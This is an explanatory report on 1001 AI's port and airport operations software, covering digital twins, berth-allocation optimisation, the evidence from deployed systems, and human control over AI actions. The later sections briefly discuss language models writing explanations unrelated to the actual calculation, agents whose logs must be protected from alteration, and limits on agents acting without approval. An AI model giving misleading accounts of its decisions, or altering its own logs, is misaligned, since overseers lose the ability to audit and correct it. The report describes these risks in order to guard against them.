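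Ordinary databases can store such a model. 1001 AI's *Senior Full-Stack Engineer* (2026) lists experience with relational databases, which keep data in tables that refer to one another. None of the seven job advertisements mentions entity resolution or graph databases, which specialise in links. This is weak evidence about the design, because job advertisements leave out a lot.

The model also needs rules. Some are physical, such as the depth of water a ship needs, while others are local policy. *PortAgent* (2025), a research system that dispatches driverless vehicles around container terminals, shows one way to supply them. It takes a map of the terminal as points and routes with their lengths, a list of vehicles and tasks, and local requirements written in everyday language. It translates the requirements into formal constraints, so a manager could write "keep trucks away from berth 4 during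 refuelling" without knowing how to program. A mistranslated rule could go unnoticed for a long time, so somebody should check the formal version. Other software can then search for the best plan that obeys the rules.

The software then has to keep the model up to date. One common method is to watch the source database for changes and copy each one as it happens. Some parts of the model will still be more current than others, because a crane may report its position every second while the maintenance department updates its plan once a day. When the Noor's arrival time changes, the software recalculates everything that depends on it, including the unloading job and the truck's collection time.

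Finally, the software should record where each value came from, when it arrived and what calculations changed it, which engineers call data lineage. If a planner asks why the truck's slot should move to the next morning, the lineage shows the agent's message about the delay and the crane's maintenance appointment. Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that operators should be able to trace every recommendation to the data, logic and alternative options behind it. He considers this more realistic than waiting for clean data, which decades-old systems will never supply. Lineage helps people find a mistake and everything that depended on it, but doesn't correct it.

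### Dashboards, data warehouses, simulations and digital twins

Several older kinds of software do part of this job. A dashboard is the simplest, because it only displays data. *Lab-Scale Gantry Crane Digital Twin Exemplar* (2025) describes a small crane whose digital counterpart has six software components, one of which is a dashboard that shows what is in the database. A port dashboard could put all five records about the Noor on one screen, but a planner would still have to spot the problem with the container.

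A data warehouse collects data from many systems in one place, mainly for reports and analysis. The computer scientist Bill Inmon officially coined the term in 1989, according to O'Reilly's *Data Engineering Described*. A warehouse is good for finding out how many trucks left empty last month. It could supply a live model with past data, but it doesn't normally contain the rules for what a crane or ship can do next.

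A simulation calculates what would happen under chosen assumptions, and can use invented data. A live model can include a simulation. Hakimi and colleagues fed real container movements into a virtual yard, then tested different ways of stacking. They compared the results by how far the cranes travelled and how often they had to move one container to reach another. They reported that the virtual yard closely matched the real one, but gave no figures for the match. They modelled only the container stacks, so their work provides little evidence about modelling a whole port.

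"Digital twin" is the closest term to what 1001 describes, though its meaning varies. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines it as a virtual representation that imitates a real system, receives updates from it, can make predictions and informs decisions. The real and virtual systems must influence each other. The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group, instead asks for "synchronized interaction at a specified frequency and fidelity", according to ExecutiveGov's *DTC Redefines ‘Digital Twin’ With Digital Engineering in Mind*. The consortium's wording is more useful to a buyer, who can turn it into a contract term such as "crane positions no more than five seconds old".

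1001's live model would be a digital twin under the National Academies' definition if it works as the company says. The main doubt is whether it meets the definition's requirement of two-way influence when the software only recommends an action and a person carries it out. But the definition covers social systems as well as machines, so it seems reasonable to count the person as part of the system.

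Klar and colleagues describe a six-level maturity scale: reality capture, replication, connection, synchronisation, interaction and autonomy. *Assessing the Maturity of Digital Twinning Solutions for Ports* (2022) explains the important step near the top of such a scale, where people can send control commands through the twin as well as see the port reflected in it. 1001's promise of "recommending or executing" actions implies at least the fifth level, interaction. Klar and colleagues cite a review that found most digital twins still at an early stage, with few using live data. That finding is several years old and a poor guide to what is possible in late 2026, but it shows that live data was a serious obstacle until recently.

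### Palantir's ontology

Palantir, an American company that sells data software to governments and businesses, has the best-documented commercial design of this kind. It calls its model an "ontology", a word from philosophy for an account of what kinds of things exist. Palantir's *Ontology building* describes the model as an "operational layer" on top of an organisation's data, which is very close to how 1001 describes its own product.

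Palantir's *Core concepts* defines an object type as a kind of thing or event, a property as one of its characteristics, and a link type as a relationship between two kinds of object. Palantir compares these with tables of data, in which each row is an object, each column a property, and a join between tables a link. In the port example, "ship" would be an object type, "expected arrival" a property, and "assigned to berth" a link type.

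The fourth part of the ontology, the action type, defines a set of changes that a user can make together. A "reassign berth" action could move the Noor to berth 5, cancel its reservation at berth 4 and notify the crane crew. The software can then write the changes back to the port's own systems, so that the berth plan still matches the model. Without this step, staff would have to enter each decision twice and would eventually forget to do so.

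Palantir's *The Ontology system* divides the design into data, logic, action and security. Logic can be anything from a simple business rule to a language model. Security applies separately to each part, so a company might let many employees test a proposed change but only a few carry it out. AI agents face the same limits because they take their permissions from a human user or a particular project.

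Palantir says on the same page that the ontology "is not a 'semantic layer'", the industry's term for software that translates database tables into business terms. But Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, updated in March 2026, calls it one. The difference is mostly marketing, since the ontology includes a semantic layer and adds actions, logic and permissions to it. The summary also calls Palantir's main product an "enterprise data operating system", so the operating system metaphor that 1001 favours isn't new.

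Similar designs already exist in 1001's own market. The consultancy BCG reports that airports leading in AI have a shared data layer and a single plan above their core systems. SOCFAI, a research project, uses one technical foundation for airports and ports, with separate AI functions for each. These examples suggest that the idea is sound and that some of the work can carry over from an airport to a port. They also mean that 1001 can't rely on the idea itself to keep competitors away. Without documentation from 1001, outsiders can't judge whether its version is better than Palantir's.

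### What staff know but no database holds

Much of the knowledge that makes a port work isn't recorded in any of its systems. An experienced planner may avoid putting two ships full of refrigerated containers at neighbouring berths because the nearest part of the yard has too few power sockets, even though every system would show both berths as available. Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that 1001 uses AI agents to collect this knowledge from operational teams and adds it to the model alongside the system data. He did not explain how the agents do this or who checks the results.

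*Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) describes an AI agent that had to reconstruct the descriptions of database tables in simulated companies. It questioned simulated employees, each of whom might know only part of the answer, and used each reply to decide whom to ask next. The agent recovered 94.9% of the information, often without speaking to the employee who originally had it. 1001 faces a similar task, because one of the first jobs in connecting a port's systems is working out what old database columns mean. However, real employees are busy, misremember things and may not want to help software that could take over part of their job.

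A deeper problem is that experts often can't explain what they do. *Expert Mind* (2026), which proposes an AI system for preserving expertise in the energy industry, describes two older methods for helping them: asking them to think aloud as they solve a problem, and using structured interviews to analyse how they approach a task. Aviation, the military and nuclear energy have all used such interviews.

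Software can also learn from experts' past decisions instead of their explanations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses language models to infer the reasoning behind examples of expert behaviour and put it into words for novices. In the port, a model could go through years of berth plans and find that planners almost never put two refrigerated cargoes side by side. It might also find habits that no longer serve a purpose, such as avoiding a berth because of a crane that the port replaced years ago. The safest approach is probably to infer a rule from past decisions and then ask a planner whether it is real.

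1001 AI's job advertisements are consistent with Abu-Ghazaleh's account but don't confirm it. The one for a machine learning engineer mentions agents and retrieval systems, which find relevant information for a language model to use. In the one for an applied AI engineer, the company asks for experience with vector stores, which are databases that can search text by meaning. These tools would suit a collection of notes from conversations with staff, but they would equally suit a search engine for maintenance manuals.

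If the method works, it could be especially valuable in the Gulf, where foreign staff may eventually leave and take their knowledge with them.

### How the model can be wrong

A stale feed is probably the most common fault and one of the easiest to miss. If the connection to the gate system fails at noon, the model will keep showing the truck's 17:00 slot even after the driver has changed it. On screen, a value that has stopped updating looks the same as one that hasn't changed. Engineers can have each source send a regular signal, even when its data hasn't changed, and mark the data as out of date when the signal stops. 1001 AI's advertisement for an infrastructure engineer includes monitoring that would "surface problems early", but this refers to the performance of AI models, and the advertisement doesn't mention data feeds.

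Sensor data can also arrive on time and still be wrong. Klar and colleagues note that faulty or poorly calibrated devices produce odd readings and gaps. A position error of a few metres hardly matters for a ship at sea, but it could put a container in the wrong stack.

Wrong matches can do more damage. *Entity Resolution in Practice* warns that one false match can merge whole groups of records. Suppose the port also expects a ship called the Noor 2, and a customs form lists only the name "Noor", with no identification number. If the software matches the form to both ships, it may treat all three records as one ship. The model would then be missing a ship, and it may offer that ship's berth to another. A rule that records with different identification numbers can never describe the same ship would prevent this particular mistake.

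Sources can also disagree when both are working properly. The ship's agent may expect the Noor at 18:00 while an estimate from its position and speed gives 19:10. Abu-Ghazaleh says the system should show the operator such gaps and conflicts and let a person decide instead of guessing. This is a good rule for serious conflicts, but arrival estimates at a busy port constantly differ by a few minutes. If the software asked about every difference, planners would soon stop reading the questions. It has to settle the small ones itself, and 1001 hasn't said how small a difference must be for the software to do so. The company seems aware of the problem. 1001 AI's *Senior Product Engineer* (2026) says the hardest part of designing the interface is "deciding what to show, what to hide".

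Some data will be missing because other organisations own them. A terminal can connect its own systems, but the trucks usually belong to haulage companies and the customs records to the government. A haulier may not want the terminal, or its competitors, to see where its vehicles are. Klar and colleagues list cooperation between a port's organisations as one of three core requirements for a port's digital twin, along with awareness of the current situation and data analysis for decisions. 1001's customer is a single operator, so its model may be excellent for the operator's own site but lack detail about everything outside it.

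The hardest faults to find in advance come from exceptions that nobody wrote down. During Ramadan, for example, crane crews might stop for half an hour at sunset to break their fast, though no timetable shows the pause. A model built in the summer of 2026 would have no live data on the pause until February 2027. Until then its predictions could be good, and the engineers and planners would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

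## How the system turns a forecast into a plan

The live model can show that the Noor's delay has broken the day's plan, but it doesn't make a new one. A system like 1001's therefore has three more jobs. The first is forecasting what is about to happen, which machine learning is well suited to because past ships and flights offer many examples to learn from. The second is finding the best response the port can carry out. This suits mathematical optimisation, which searches for the best choice that obeys a set of rules. The third is explaining that response to the people in charge, which suits language models.

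1001 has not published which methods it uses or how it combines them. Its advertisement for a machine learning engineer lists experience with language models and agents as a requirement, but puts forecasting, optimisation, simulation and operations research (the mathematics of running things efficiently) only under "nice to have". That is a little surprising for a company that promises to find the best action, but this is one advertisement, and 1001 may already employ optimisation specialists.

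### Forecasting the delay

A port usually learns of a delay from the ship's agent, who may report it late or be too hopeful about the new arrival time. Machine learning software trained on past voyages can make a separate estimate, based on how long ships in a similar position, at a similar speed and in similar weather took to arrive. *Beyond the Next Port* (2026) is about forecasting the later stages of a voyage too, which could warn Jeddah of a delay while the ship still has another port to visit first.

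The port also needs to know how long the ship will stay. Forecasters have traditionally relied on fixed facts such as the ship's specifications or its number of containers, which don't reflect how quickly port conditions change, according to Air Freight News. A team at Pusan National University in South Korea instead used measures of the port's queues over time. Queues matter because the same ship with the same cargo can take much longer on a crowded day.

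An aircraft that lands 40 minutes late can still leave on time if its schedule has an hour to spare. *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (2025) presents a forecast that accounts for this ability to absorb delays.

A forecast can easily be made to look better than it is. If the training data include the crane breakdowns during each ship's stay, the software will predict past stays very well, but nobody knows about a breakdown before it happens. A fair test uses only the information the port had when it had to decide.

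### Three ships and two berths

Choosing a berth and a start time for each ship is called the berth allocation problem. The usual aim is to minimise the weighted sum of the time each ship spends in port, from arrival to departure. March Moya, Schulte and colleagues (2027), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Dynamic Berth Allocation Problem*, use a formula that amounts to this:

total cost = the sum, over all ships, of w × (s + h − a)

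Here *a* is the time the ship arrives, *s* the time the port starts to serve it, *h* the hours of work it needs, and *w* a weight for its importance. The port can't serve a ship before it arrives, so *s* must be at least *a*. A berth holds one ship at a time, so the next ship has to wait until the previous one finishes, at *s + h*.

Suppose a port has two identical berths. Ship A is due at 08:00 and needs six hours, B is due at 09:00 and needs four, and C is due at 10:00 and needs five. The port plans to put A in berth 1 and B in berth 2, followed by C. Then A is delayed until 12:00. The port can keep berth 1 for A, or it can give berth 1 to C and serve A in berth 2 after B.

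| Ship | Original plan: keep berth 1 for A | Swap: give berth 1 to C |
|---|---|---|
| A, arrives 12:00 | 12:00–18:00, so 6 hours in port | 13:00–19:00, so 7 hours in port |
| B, arrives 09:00 | 09:00–13:00, so 4 hours in port | 09:00–13:00, so 4 hours in port |
| C, arrives 10:00 | 13:00–18:00, so 8 hours in port | 10:00–15:00, so 5 hours in port |
| Total | 18 ship-hours | 16 ship-hours |

If all three ships matter equally, the port should make the swap. But the original plan still works and totals 18 ship-hours, the same as if A had been on time. Software that only looks for conflicts would therefore raise no alert, and the port would miss the better plan that the delay has made possible. Abu-Ghazaleh made a similar argument in his interview with Asharq Al-Awsat, saying that ordinary automation can send an alert or apply a fixed rule, but a serious disruption requires reassessing the whole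 operation.

The better plan depends on how much more important A is than the others. With a weight of 3 for A, the original plan totals 18 + 4 + 8 = 30 and the swap totals 21 + 4 + 5 = 30, so the plans tie. Above 3, the original plan is better. The swap delays A by one hour and saves C three, so it is worthwhile only if an hour of A's time matters less than three hours of C's.

No algorithm can work out that number from the arrival times. Ship A might be carrying medicine, or it might belong to the port's biggest customer, and people will disagree about how much either should count. *Mathematical Programming-Driven Daily Berth Planning in Xiamen Port* (Zhen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a container terminal in the Chinese port where the operators set the weights themselves. They gave higher weights to large ships with more cargo, but their own judgement, emergencies and demands from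 the government and maritime authorities could also affect the numbers.

A port that buys such a system should therefore know who chose the weights. If it keeps the supplier's default settings, the supplier in effect decides which shipping line waits. The port may also want a limit on how long any ship can wait, because a plan can have an excellent weighted total and still leave one small ship at anchor all day.

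### Cranes, trucks and uncertain arrivals

The example is small enough to check by hand, because there are only 24 ways to assign three ships to two numbered berths and order them at each berth. For 26 ships and five berths, there are about 10^31. Solvers, the programs that do the optimisation, can rule out huge groups of bad plans without examining each one, but no known method solves berth allocation quickly in every case. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *New Model Speeds Up Ship Scheduling at the World’s Busiest Ports* describes a model that manages hundreds of ships, using two techniques to split a large problem into smaller ones.

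Cranes make the problem harder because they change how long each ship needs. Suppose the port has two cranes at each berth, and the handling times above assume two cranes per ship. B then needs eight crane-hours. Berth 1 is empty from 09:00 to 10:00, so its cranes could move along the quay and help with B. Four cranes would finish half of B's work by 10:00, and two could finish the rest by 12:00, just as A arrives. No ship would wait, the total would fall from 16 ship-hours to 14, and there would be no need to argue over A's weight.

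Software that chooses the berths first and the cranes afterwards cannot find this better plan. But the plan works only if B is long enough for four cranes to operate safely side by side. *Robust Metaheuristics under Uncertainty for Berth Allocation and Quay Crane Assignment* (Xu, Li and Luo, 2026) sets out the combined problem with such rules, including a minimum distance between cranes and a maximum number per ship. It also includes the tides, which can limit when a ship may start.

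Real ports have rules that a general model would leave out. The Xiamen terminal plans positions along its quay to the metre, and each ship needs suitable bollards (the posts that hold its mooring lines) and fenders big enough to cushion it. When the quay is crowded, moving one ship a few metres to reach a bollard can force changes to the whole plan. The designers left detailed crane schedules out of the system, partly because the berth changes these would have caused might have been impractical for the terminal and the organisations it works with.

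The plan also affects truck drivers, who don't work for the port. Under the swap, A's containers come off an hour later than they would if the port kept berth 1 for A. If 100 drivers have come for them, the port saves two ship-hours, but the drivers wait up to 100 extra hours in total. The swap might still be right, because an hour of a large ship's time is expensive, but the port would need a weight for drivers' time to decide.

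The best plan can also depend on how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose A's weight is 2.5 and the port has to settle the berths at 08:00. If A is certain to arrive at 12:00, the swap makes it wait one hour, which is a weighted wait of 2.5. The original plan makes C wait three hours, a weighted wait of 3, so the swap is better. Now suppose A is equally likely to arrive at 10:00 or 14:00. The average is still 12:00, but under the swap A would wait either three hours or not at all, for an average weighted wait of 3.75. The weighted wait under the original plan is still 3, so that plan is now better. A system that passes only the average arrival time from the forecast to the optimiser would choose the wrong plan.

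One remedy is robust optimisation, which looks for a plan that works across many possible arrival times and breakdowns. Xu and colleagues review versions that keep a large set of candidate plans, test them under different conditions, and repeatedly alter and combine the better ones. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) applies a related method to aviation, distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for a plan that should still work reasonably well if the forecast's probabilities are somewhat wrong.

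Another remedy is to make a new plan whenever new information arrives. But crews and truck drivers can't follow a plan that changes every ten minutes, even if the software needs only seconds to produce it. A sensible system would penalize each change and keep the current plan when the gain is small.

### Explaining the plan

An optimiser produces a table of berths and times, which alone gives a planner little reason to trust the plan. A language model could turn the table into a short explanation, such as "Give berth 1 to C. A will wait one hour, but C will leave three hours earlier." Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that the system presents its proposed plan with its reasoning, and that a person makes the final decision.

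A language model can write a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with the calculation. It might write that C went first because its cargo was urgent, when all the weights were equal. A safer design has the optimiser also calculate the best alternative, and limits the language model to describing the differences between the two plans. Ordinary code can then check every number in the explanation against both.

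The best language models can also write an optimisation program from a description of the port, and could easily solve the three-ship example without one. For a full port, a solver is still better for producing the final plan, because it applies every rule it is given and can often calculate how far its plan could be from the best possible one.

### Results from similar systems

The strongest recent results come from simulations. March Moya and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to assign ships to berths one at a time. They tested it on 2,700 randomly generated cases with 80 to 120 ships and 5 to 15 berths. The software's schedules had a weighted cost about 20% lower on average than those produced by the best simple rule, which serves the ship with the highest ratio of importance to handling time. First come, first served had a weighted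 cost more than four times that of the best simple rule.

The software can also deliberately leave a berth empty. In the three-ship example, the simple rule would give berth 1 to C at 10:00 however important A was, because A hadn't arrived. The trained software could keep the berth open for A. It has an unfair advantage, though, because it receives the exact arrival times of ships still at sea, while the rules ignore those ships. With realistic forecasts, the gain would probably be smaller.

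The improvement ranged from about 6% in the most crowded cases to 46% in the least crowded. That is a little disappointing, since crowded ports need the most help, although a 6% improvement on a very long queue can still save many hours. March Moya and colleagues also gave Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, 30 minutes per case. Gurobi often beat the trained software when berths were plentiful, but it found no workable plan in about 15% of all cases. They say their method still needs testing on data from real ports.

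The Xiamen study is better evidence because the terminal uses the system. Three experienced planners used to spend at least two hours every morning planning the 24 hours from noon. Zhen and colleagues first compared the software's plans with the planners' own on selected days, including normal days, busy days and days with equipment out of service. The software's plans had 15.54% less weighted waiting time. This compared only plans, so it doesn't show how long ships would actually have waited.

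The terminal adopted the system in late 2021. In 2022, ships waited about 2.9 hours on average, 15% less than the year before, even though demand for berths rose by nearly 20%. The weighted total waiting time stayed roughly level, which is consistent with nearly 20% more ships each waiting 15% less on average.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the software. The study compares one year with the next and has no control group. Waiting times would probably have fallen somewhat in 2022 anyway, because 2021 was unusually bad, with a typhoon and maintenance work in July and August that pushed the average delay on busy days to 18.6 hours. But the extra ships should have made waiting times longer, so the system probably helped, perhaps by less than 15%.

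Zhen and colleagues also note that the terminal's container traffic grew by 4.18% in 2022, compared with an average of 3.22% for the whole port, and that no other terminal had the system. This is weaker evidence because the terminal opened 15 new routes that year, and its traffic had grown by 15% in 2021, when the planners still did nearly all the work by hand.

The most convincing result is that planning time fell from at least two hours to about 15 minutes, a change too large to be easily explained by the weather or demand. The terminal now needs only one part-time planner to check and monitor the plan. Zhen and colleagues value the labour saving at 600,000 yuan a year, or about $84,000, but this counts the full salaries of all three planners without subtracting the cost of the one who remains. One of the study's five authors works for the terminal's parent group, which has an interest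 in a good result.

The Xiamen system does less than 1001 promises. It makes a daily plan and doesn't model uncertainty in arrivals or crane speeds, so people still have to monitor the plan and change it when necessary. But the terminal required the software to calculate a plan within ten seconds, so rerunning it after a delay should be practical.

*Ship Scheduling for Taicang Port* offers a smaller piece of evidence from another Chinese port. It describes software that schedules ships through narrow, busy channels, which one terminal has adopted as a pilot. The paper estimates that the software could save that terminal about $512,000 a year in labour and losses, and estimates the increase in revenue from the whole system at about $5.66 million a year.

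Airports face much the same problem, with runways and gates instead of berths. *Real-time optimal delay minimization algorithms for aircraft on a same runway* (2026) is one of many studies of the runway problem. Order matters more for aircraft than for ships because a small aircraft must stay farther behind a large one to avoid its turbulence.

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration ran a live test of software at Charlotte Douglas International Airport in North Carolina from 2017 to 2021. Aircraft normally leave the gate when they are ready and may then queue for the runway with their engines running. The software forecast when each aircraft would be ready and when the runway would have room, so that some could wait at the gate with their engines off. NASA put the saving at more than a million gallons of jet fuel over the test. That figure is an estimate, because nobody could directly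 measure the fuel the aircraft would otherwise have burned in the queue.

The research project SOCFAI forecasts that its airport system will reduce the work of manual coordination by 10–15%. This figure refers to staff effort, not delays.

The idea isn't new in the Gulf either. *The berth allocation problem in bulk ports* (2011) grew out of a collaboration with Saqr port in Ras Al Khaimah, in the UAE. It presents an optimisation model that links berths with storage yards, but its results are preliminary calculations on cases inspired by the port's data.

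### 1001's own results

1001 does not appear to have published any measured results. In the June release on Wamda, Abu-Ghazaleh said that the Gulf's business leaders want systems that "deliver measurable results", but the release contains no figures showing that 1001's software has reduced delays, cut costs or improved anything else.

The company has had little time to produce one. Kene-Okafor (2025) reported in *Scale AI alum raises $9M for AI serving critical industries in MENA* that the product was still under development in October 2025. At the time, Abu-Ghazaleh described what the software was meant to do at an airport, such as automatically rerouting fuel trucks and sending cleaning crews to another gate. A system installed in early 2026 could have several months of data by now, but the war with Iran would make any comparison with 2025 almost meaningless for a Gulf port or airport.

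Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that a single use case can generate more than $100 million in value in its first year. This is the nearest thing to a result, but he named no customer and gave no calculation. The figure is about 18 times the revenue increase estimated for Taicang and about 70 times the $1.4 million a year that Zhen and colleagues expect from extending their system to Xiamen's other container terminals.

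The claim could be true. An airline that spends $10 billion a year would need to save only 1% to reach $100 million, and a large energy company might need to save an even smaller share. But the published port studies suggest that $100 million would be an exceptional outcome for berth planning, so a customer should ask which operation the figure refers to.

A port could test 1001's software fairly by using the software in some weeks and the port's usual planning method in others, chosen at random, for several months. The port should set the weights before the test begins, because anyone who can choose them afterwards can make either method look better. During the test, it should record how long ships actually wait.

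## When the system recommends and when it acts

A new berth plan has no effect until a person or the software carries it out. Until then, somebody can still notice a mistake and discard the plan. 1001 wants its software to carry out some decisions itself. *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambitions put human oversight in focus* (Hussain, 2026) describes businesses there debating how far such systems should go, weighing faster automated responses against human judgement and accountability.

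### From analysis to action

Software can have four degrees of authority over an operation. The table applies them to the Noor, the late ship in the earlier example. The times are rough estimates.

| Step | What the software does | Who can catch an error | Time to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Reports that the Noor will be four hours late | The planner, who decides what to do about it | Usually hours |
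| Recommendation | Proposes berth 5, and the planner makes the arrangements | The planner, and the crane and gate staff whom the planner contacts | Minutes to hours |
| Execution after approval | Prepares the change and makes it when the planner clicks "approve" | The planner | As long as the planner spends reading, perhaps a minute |
| Execution without approval | Makes the change and tells the planner afterwards | Anyone who notices the effects | None before the change, and sometimes very little after it |

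Abu-Ghazaleh told Asharq Al-Awsat that mistakes at the analysis stage are fairly harmless because a person can spot them before they do any damage. But a missing report is harder to spot than a wrong one. If the software never reports the Noor's delay, the planner has nothing to check, and a planner who has come to rely on the software may not look anywhere else.

If the system only recommends the berth change, the planner has to arrange it and will probably phone the crane supervisor, who may know that crane 7 is about to go out of service. If the planner can just click "approve", that call is no longer needed, and the supervisor loses the chance to object.

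A person can still supervise a system that acts without approval. The business publisher IT Revolution distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" systems, which can't act without a person's input, from "human-on-the-loop" systems, which act independently while a person monitors them and can step in. The second arrangement works only if the person has time to intervene. A planner can veto a berth change if the software announces it and waits five minutes, but has little chance to do so if the software makes hundreds of changes an hour and each takes effect at once.

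### What 1001 has said about human control

In October 2025, Abu-Ghazaleh told Kene-Okafor that 1001's software would reroute vehicles, reassign crews and adjust operations "without human intervention". The company was a little more cautious in its own release on Wamda that month, promising "minimal human intervention".

In the June 2026 release, also on Wamda, 1001 described its software as "recommending or executing the best action". The company did not say which actions the software would only recommend and which it would execute.

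In his interview with Asharq Al-Awsat, published on 9 July, Abu-Ghazaleh put much more weight on human control. He said that the operator makes the final decision on the new plan for a late ship, that people must remain in control, and that the system should earn more autonomy "one decision at a time".

Taken literally, the October and July statements conflict, because no person makes the final decision when software reassigns a crew by itself. But in October he was talking about fuel trucks and cleaning crews, and in July about a plan involving berths, cranes, trucks and trains. A company could sensibly let software reassign the crews and leave decisions about berths to people. He also didn't rule out autonomy in July, since he said the system must be able to explain every "recommendation or action".

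His audience may explain some of the change. In October he was speaking to a technology news site about a product still under development, and in July to a newspaper that his potential Saudi customers read. A founder has reason to stress automation when raising money and control when selling to ports. 1001 may also have learned that its first customers wanted more say.

It would be hard for 1001 to have people approve every decision its software makes. In the June release, Abu-Ghazaleh said that business leaders want systems that make "thousands of real-time decisions they can trust". Suppose an operator's software makes 2,000 decisions a day and each takes a person one minute to review. The reviews would take about 33 hours a day, more than four people could do in eight-hour shifts. The operator would have to let the software make most decisions alone, group them into larger plans for review,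 or accept reviews too quick to be of much use.

Most likely, 1001 always intended its software to both recommend and act, and has only changed which of the two it emphasises. A list of the actions the software may take without approval would settle the question, but 1001 has not published one.

### A cleaning crew at the wrong gate

In the July interview, Abu-Ghazaleh set three requirements for trusting such a system. It must be consistently reliable, be able to explain its reasoning, and record every step so that people can audit its decisions and reverse them when necessary. How much each requirement helps depends heavily on the decision.

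Suppose an airport's software sends out cleaning crews 400 times a day and picks the wrong gate once in every 200. If each misdirected crew loses ten minutes finding the right aircraft, the two mistakes waste 20 minutes of crew time a day. If every crew instead had to wait one minute for a supervisor's approval, the airport would lose 400 minutes, so it should let the software act.

The software doesn't need to be extremely reliable here, and nobody needs a written explanation, because the crew can see that there is no aircraft at the gate. Reversing the decision means sending the crew somewhere else. The record is useful mainly for finding patterns. For example, if most mistakes involve the same pier, its gate data may be out of date.

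The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but sometimes they won't be. If the whole gate feed stops updating, the software could send every crew to the wrong place within half an hour. The airport could guard against this by limiting how many crews the software may reassign in an hour without approval.

### A decision that nobody can undo in time

Suppose the software manages electricity at an industrial site and cuts power to one building to prevent an overload. The software has no data showing that the building contains pumps that cool a furnace. An engineer can restore power within minutes, but by then the furnace may be damaged. A perfect record of the software's actions would help investigators afterwards, but it wouldn't prevent the damage.

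"Reversed" can therefore mean restoring an earlier database entry, which software can almost always do, or restoring the physical situation, which can get harder during the day. At 14:00, the port can move the Noor from berth 4 to berth 5 by sending a few messages. At 18:30, with the ship tied up and crane 7 unloading it, the same change would require tugs, a pilot and a long interruption. The port could use ordinary code to let the software change berths freely until the ship starts its approach and require approval after that.

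It is also much harder to show that software can be trusted to make serious decisions on its own, because they tend to be rare. After a month, the airport would have a record of 12,000 crew assignments, including about 60 mistakes, and would know the error rate fairly precisely. The industrial site might need to cut power to a building four times a year, so after ten years it would have a record of only 40 decisions. Even if all 40 were right, software that was wrong 7% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of matching that record. "One decision at a time" is a good policy for frequent, minor decisions, but for rare and dangerous ones the operator has to rely on simulations and deliberate tests.

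Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for a person to approve them. Protective relays in electricity networks already disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, without human approval. But relays follow simple rules that engineers can test thoroughly. The need for speed is a good reason to automate a decision, but not to give it to a language model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control systems.

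Their main reason is that such models can invent plausible but false information. Six agencies gave a similar warning about AI agents (software that uses a model to plan and take actions) in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They note that language models still make mistakes quite often and that an agent may act differently when given the same instructions twice. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 90% of the time, if the errors are independent and it doesn't correct them.

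Models have improved quickly, so a general figure for their reliability would soon be out of date, and it would be of little use to a port assessing how they would perform on its own berths. An optimiser is easier to test than an agent because it normally produces the same plan from the same data and settings. If 1001 uses an optimiser to choose the plan and a language model only to explain it, some of these warnings apply less strongly to its product.

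The agencies warn that an agent's logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely organised, and that when several agents share a task, it can be hard to work out which one caused an error. They recommend denying agents permission to alter the logs. In their guidance on industrial systems, CISA and its partners add that the log should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the planner or the software moved the Noor.

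### Do people catch the mistakes?

Human approval protects an operation only if the person sometimes says no for good reasons. Psychologists have for decades studied "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, while others did not. The aid was usually right, and the instruments were always accurate. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments showed it was wrong.

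Experts have the same problem as students in a simulator, who have less training and less at stake than a port planner. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

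If planners behaved like the most experienced radiologists, they would approve roughly half of the bad plans. Their review would still be worthwhile because it would halve the number of bad plans that reach the quay, but they would have far less control than "the final decision remains with the operator" suggests. The comparison is loose. Planners can phone a colleague or look out of the window, which should help. But a port would never buy software that was wrong 30% of the time, and people probably become less watchful when mistakes are rare.

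Skitka and her colleagues found a partial remedy in a follow-up experiment in 2000. People made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An operator can apply this fairly easily by recording who approved each plan and later reviewing a sample of approvals. But it has to judge planners on their decisions as well as their speed, or they will learn to rush approvals.

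Another remedy comes from airport baggage screening, where software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-ray display to check that screeners are paying attention. A port could do the same by occasionally presenting a plan with a known fault and cancelling it if the planner clicks "approve". The port could then measure how often its planners catch faults. Few planners would enjoy this, and the port should use the results to improve the system, not to punish people.

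The most important remedy is to depend less on approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend hard limits that an agent can't override, such as lists of forbidden actions and the narrowest permissions that the task allows. They also advise that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. In the port, a program separate from the AI could reject any plan that puts a ship at a berth too shallow for it, no matter who approved the plan. Such limits work only for dangers that someone foresaw, so they would not have saved the furnace unless an engineer had recorded what the pumps were for.

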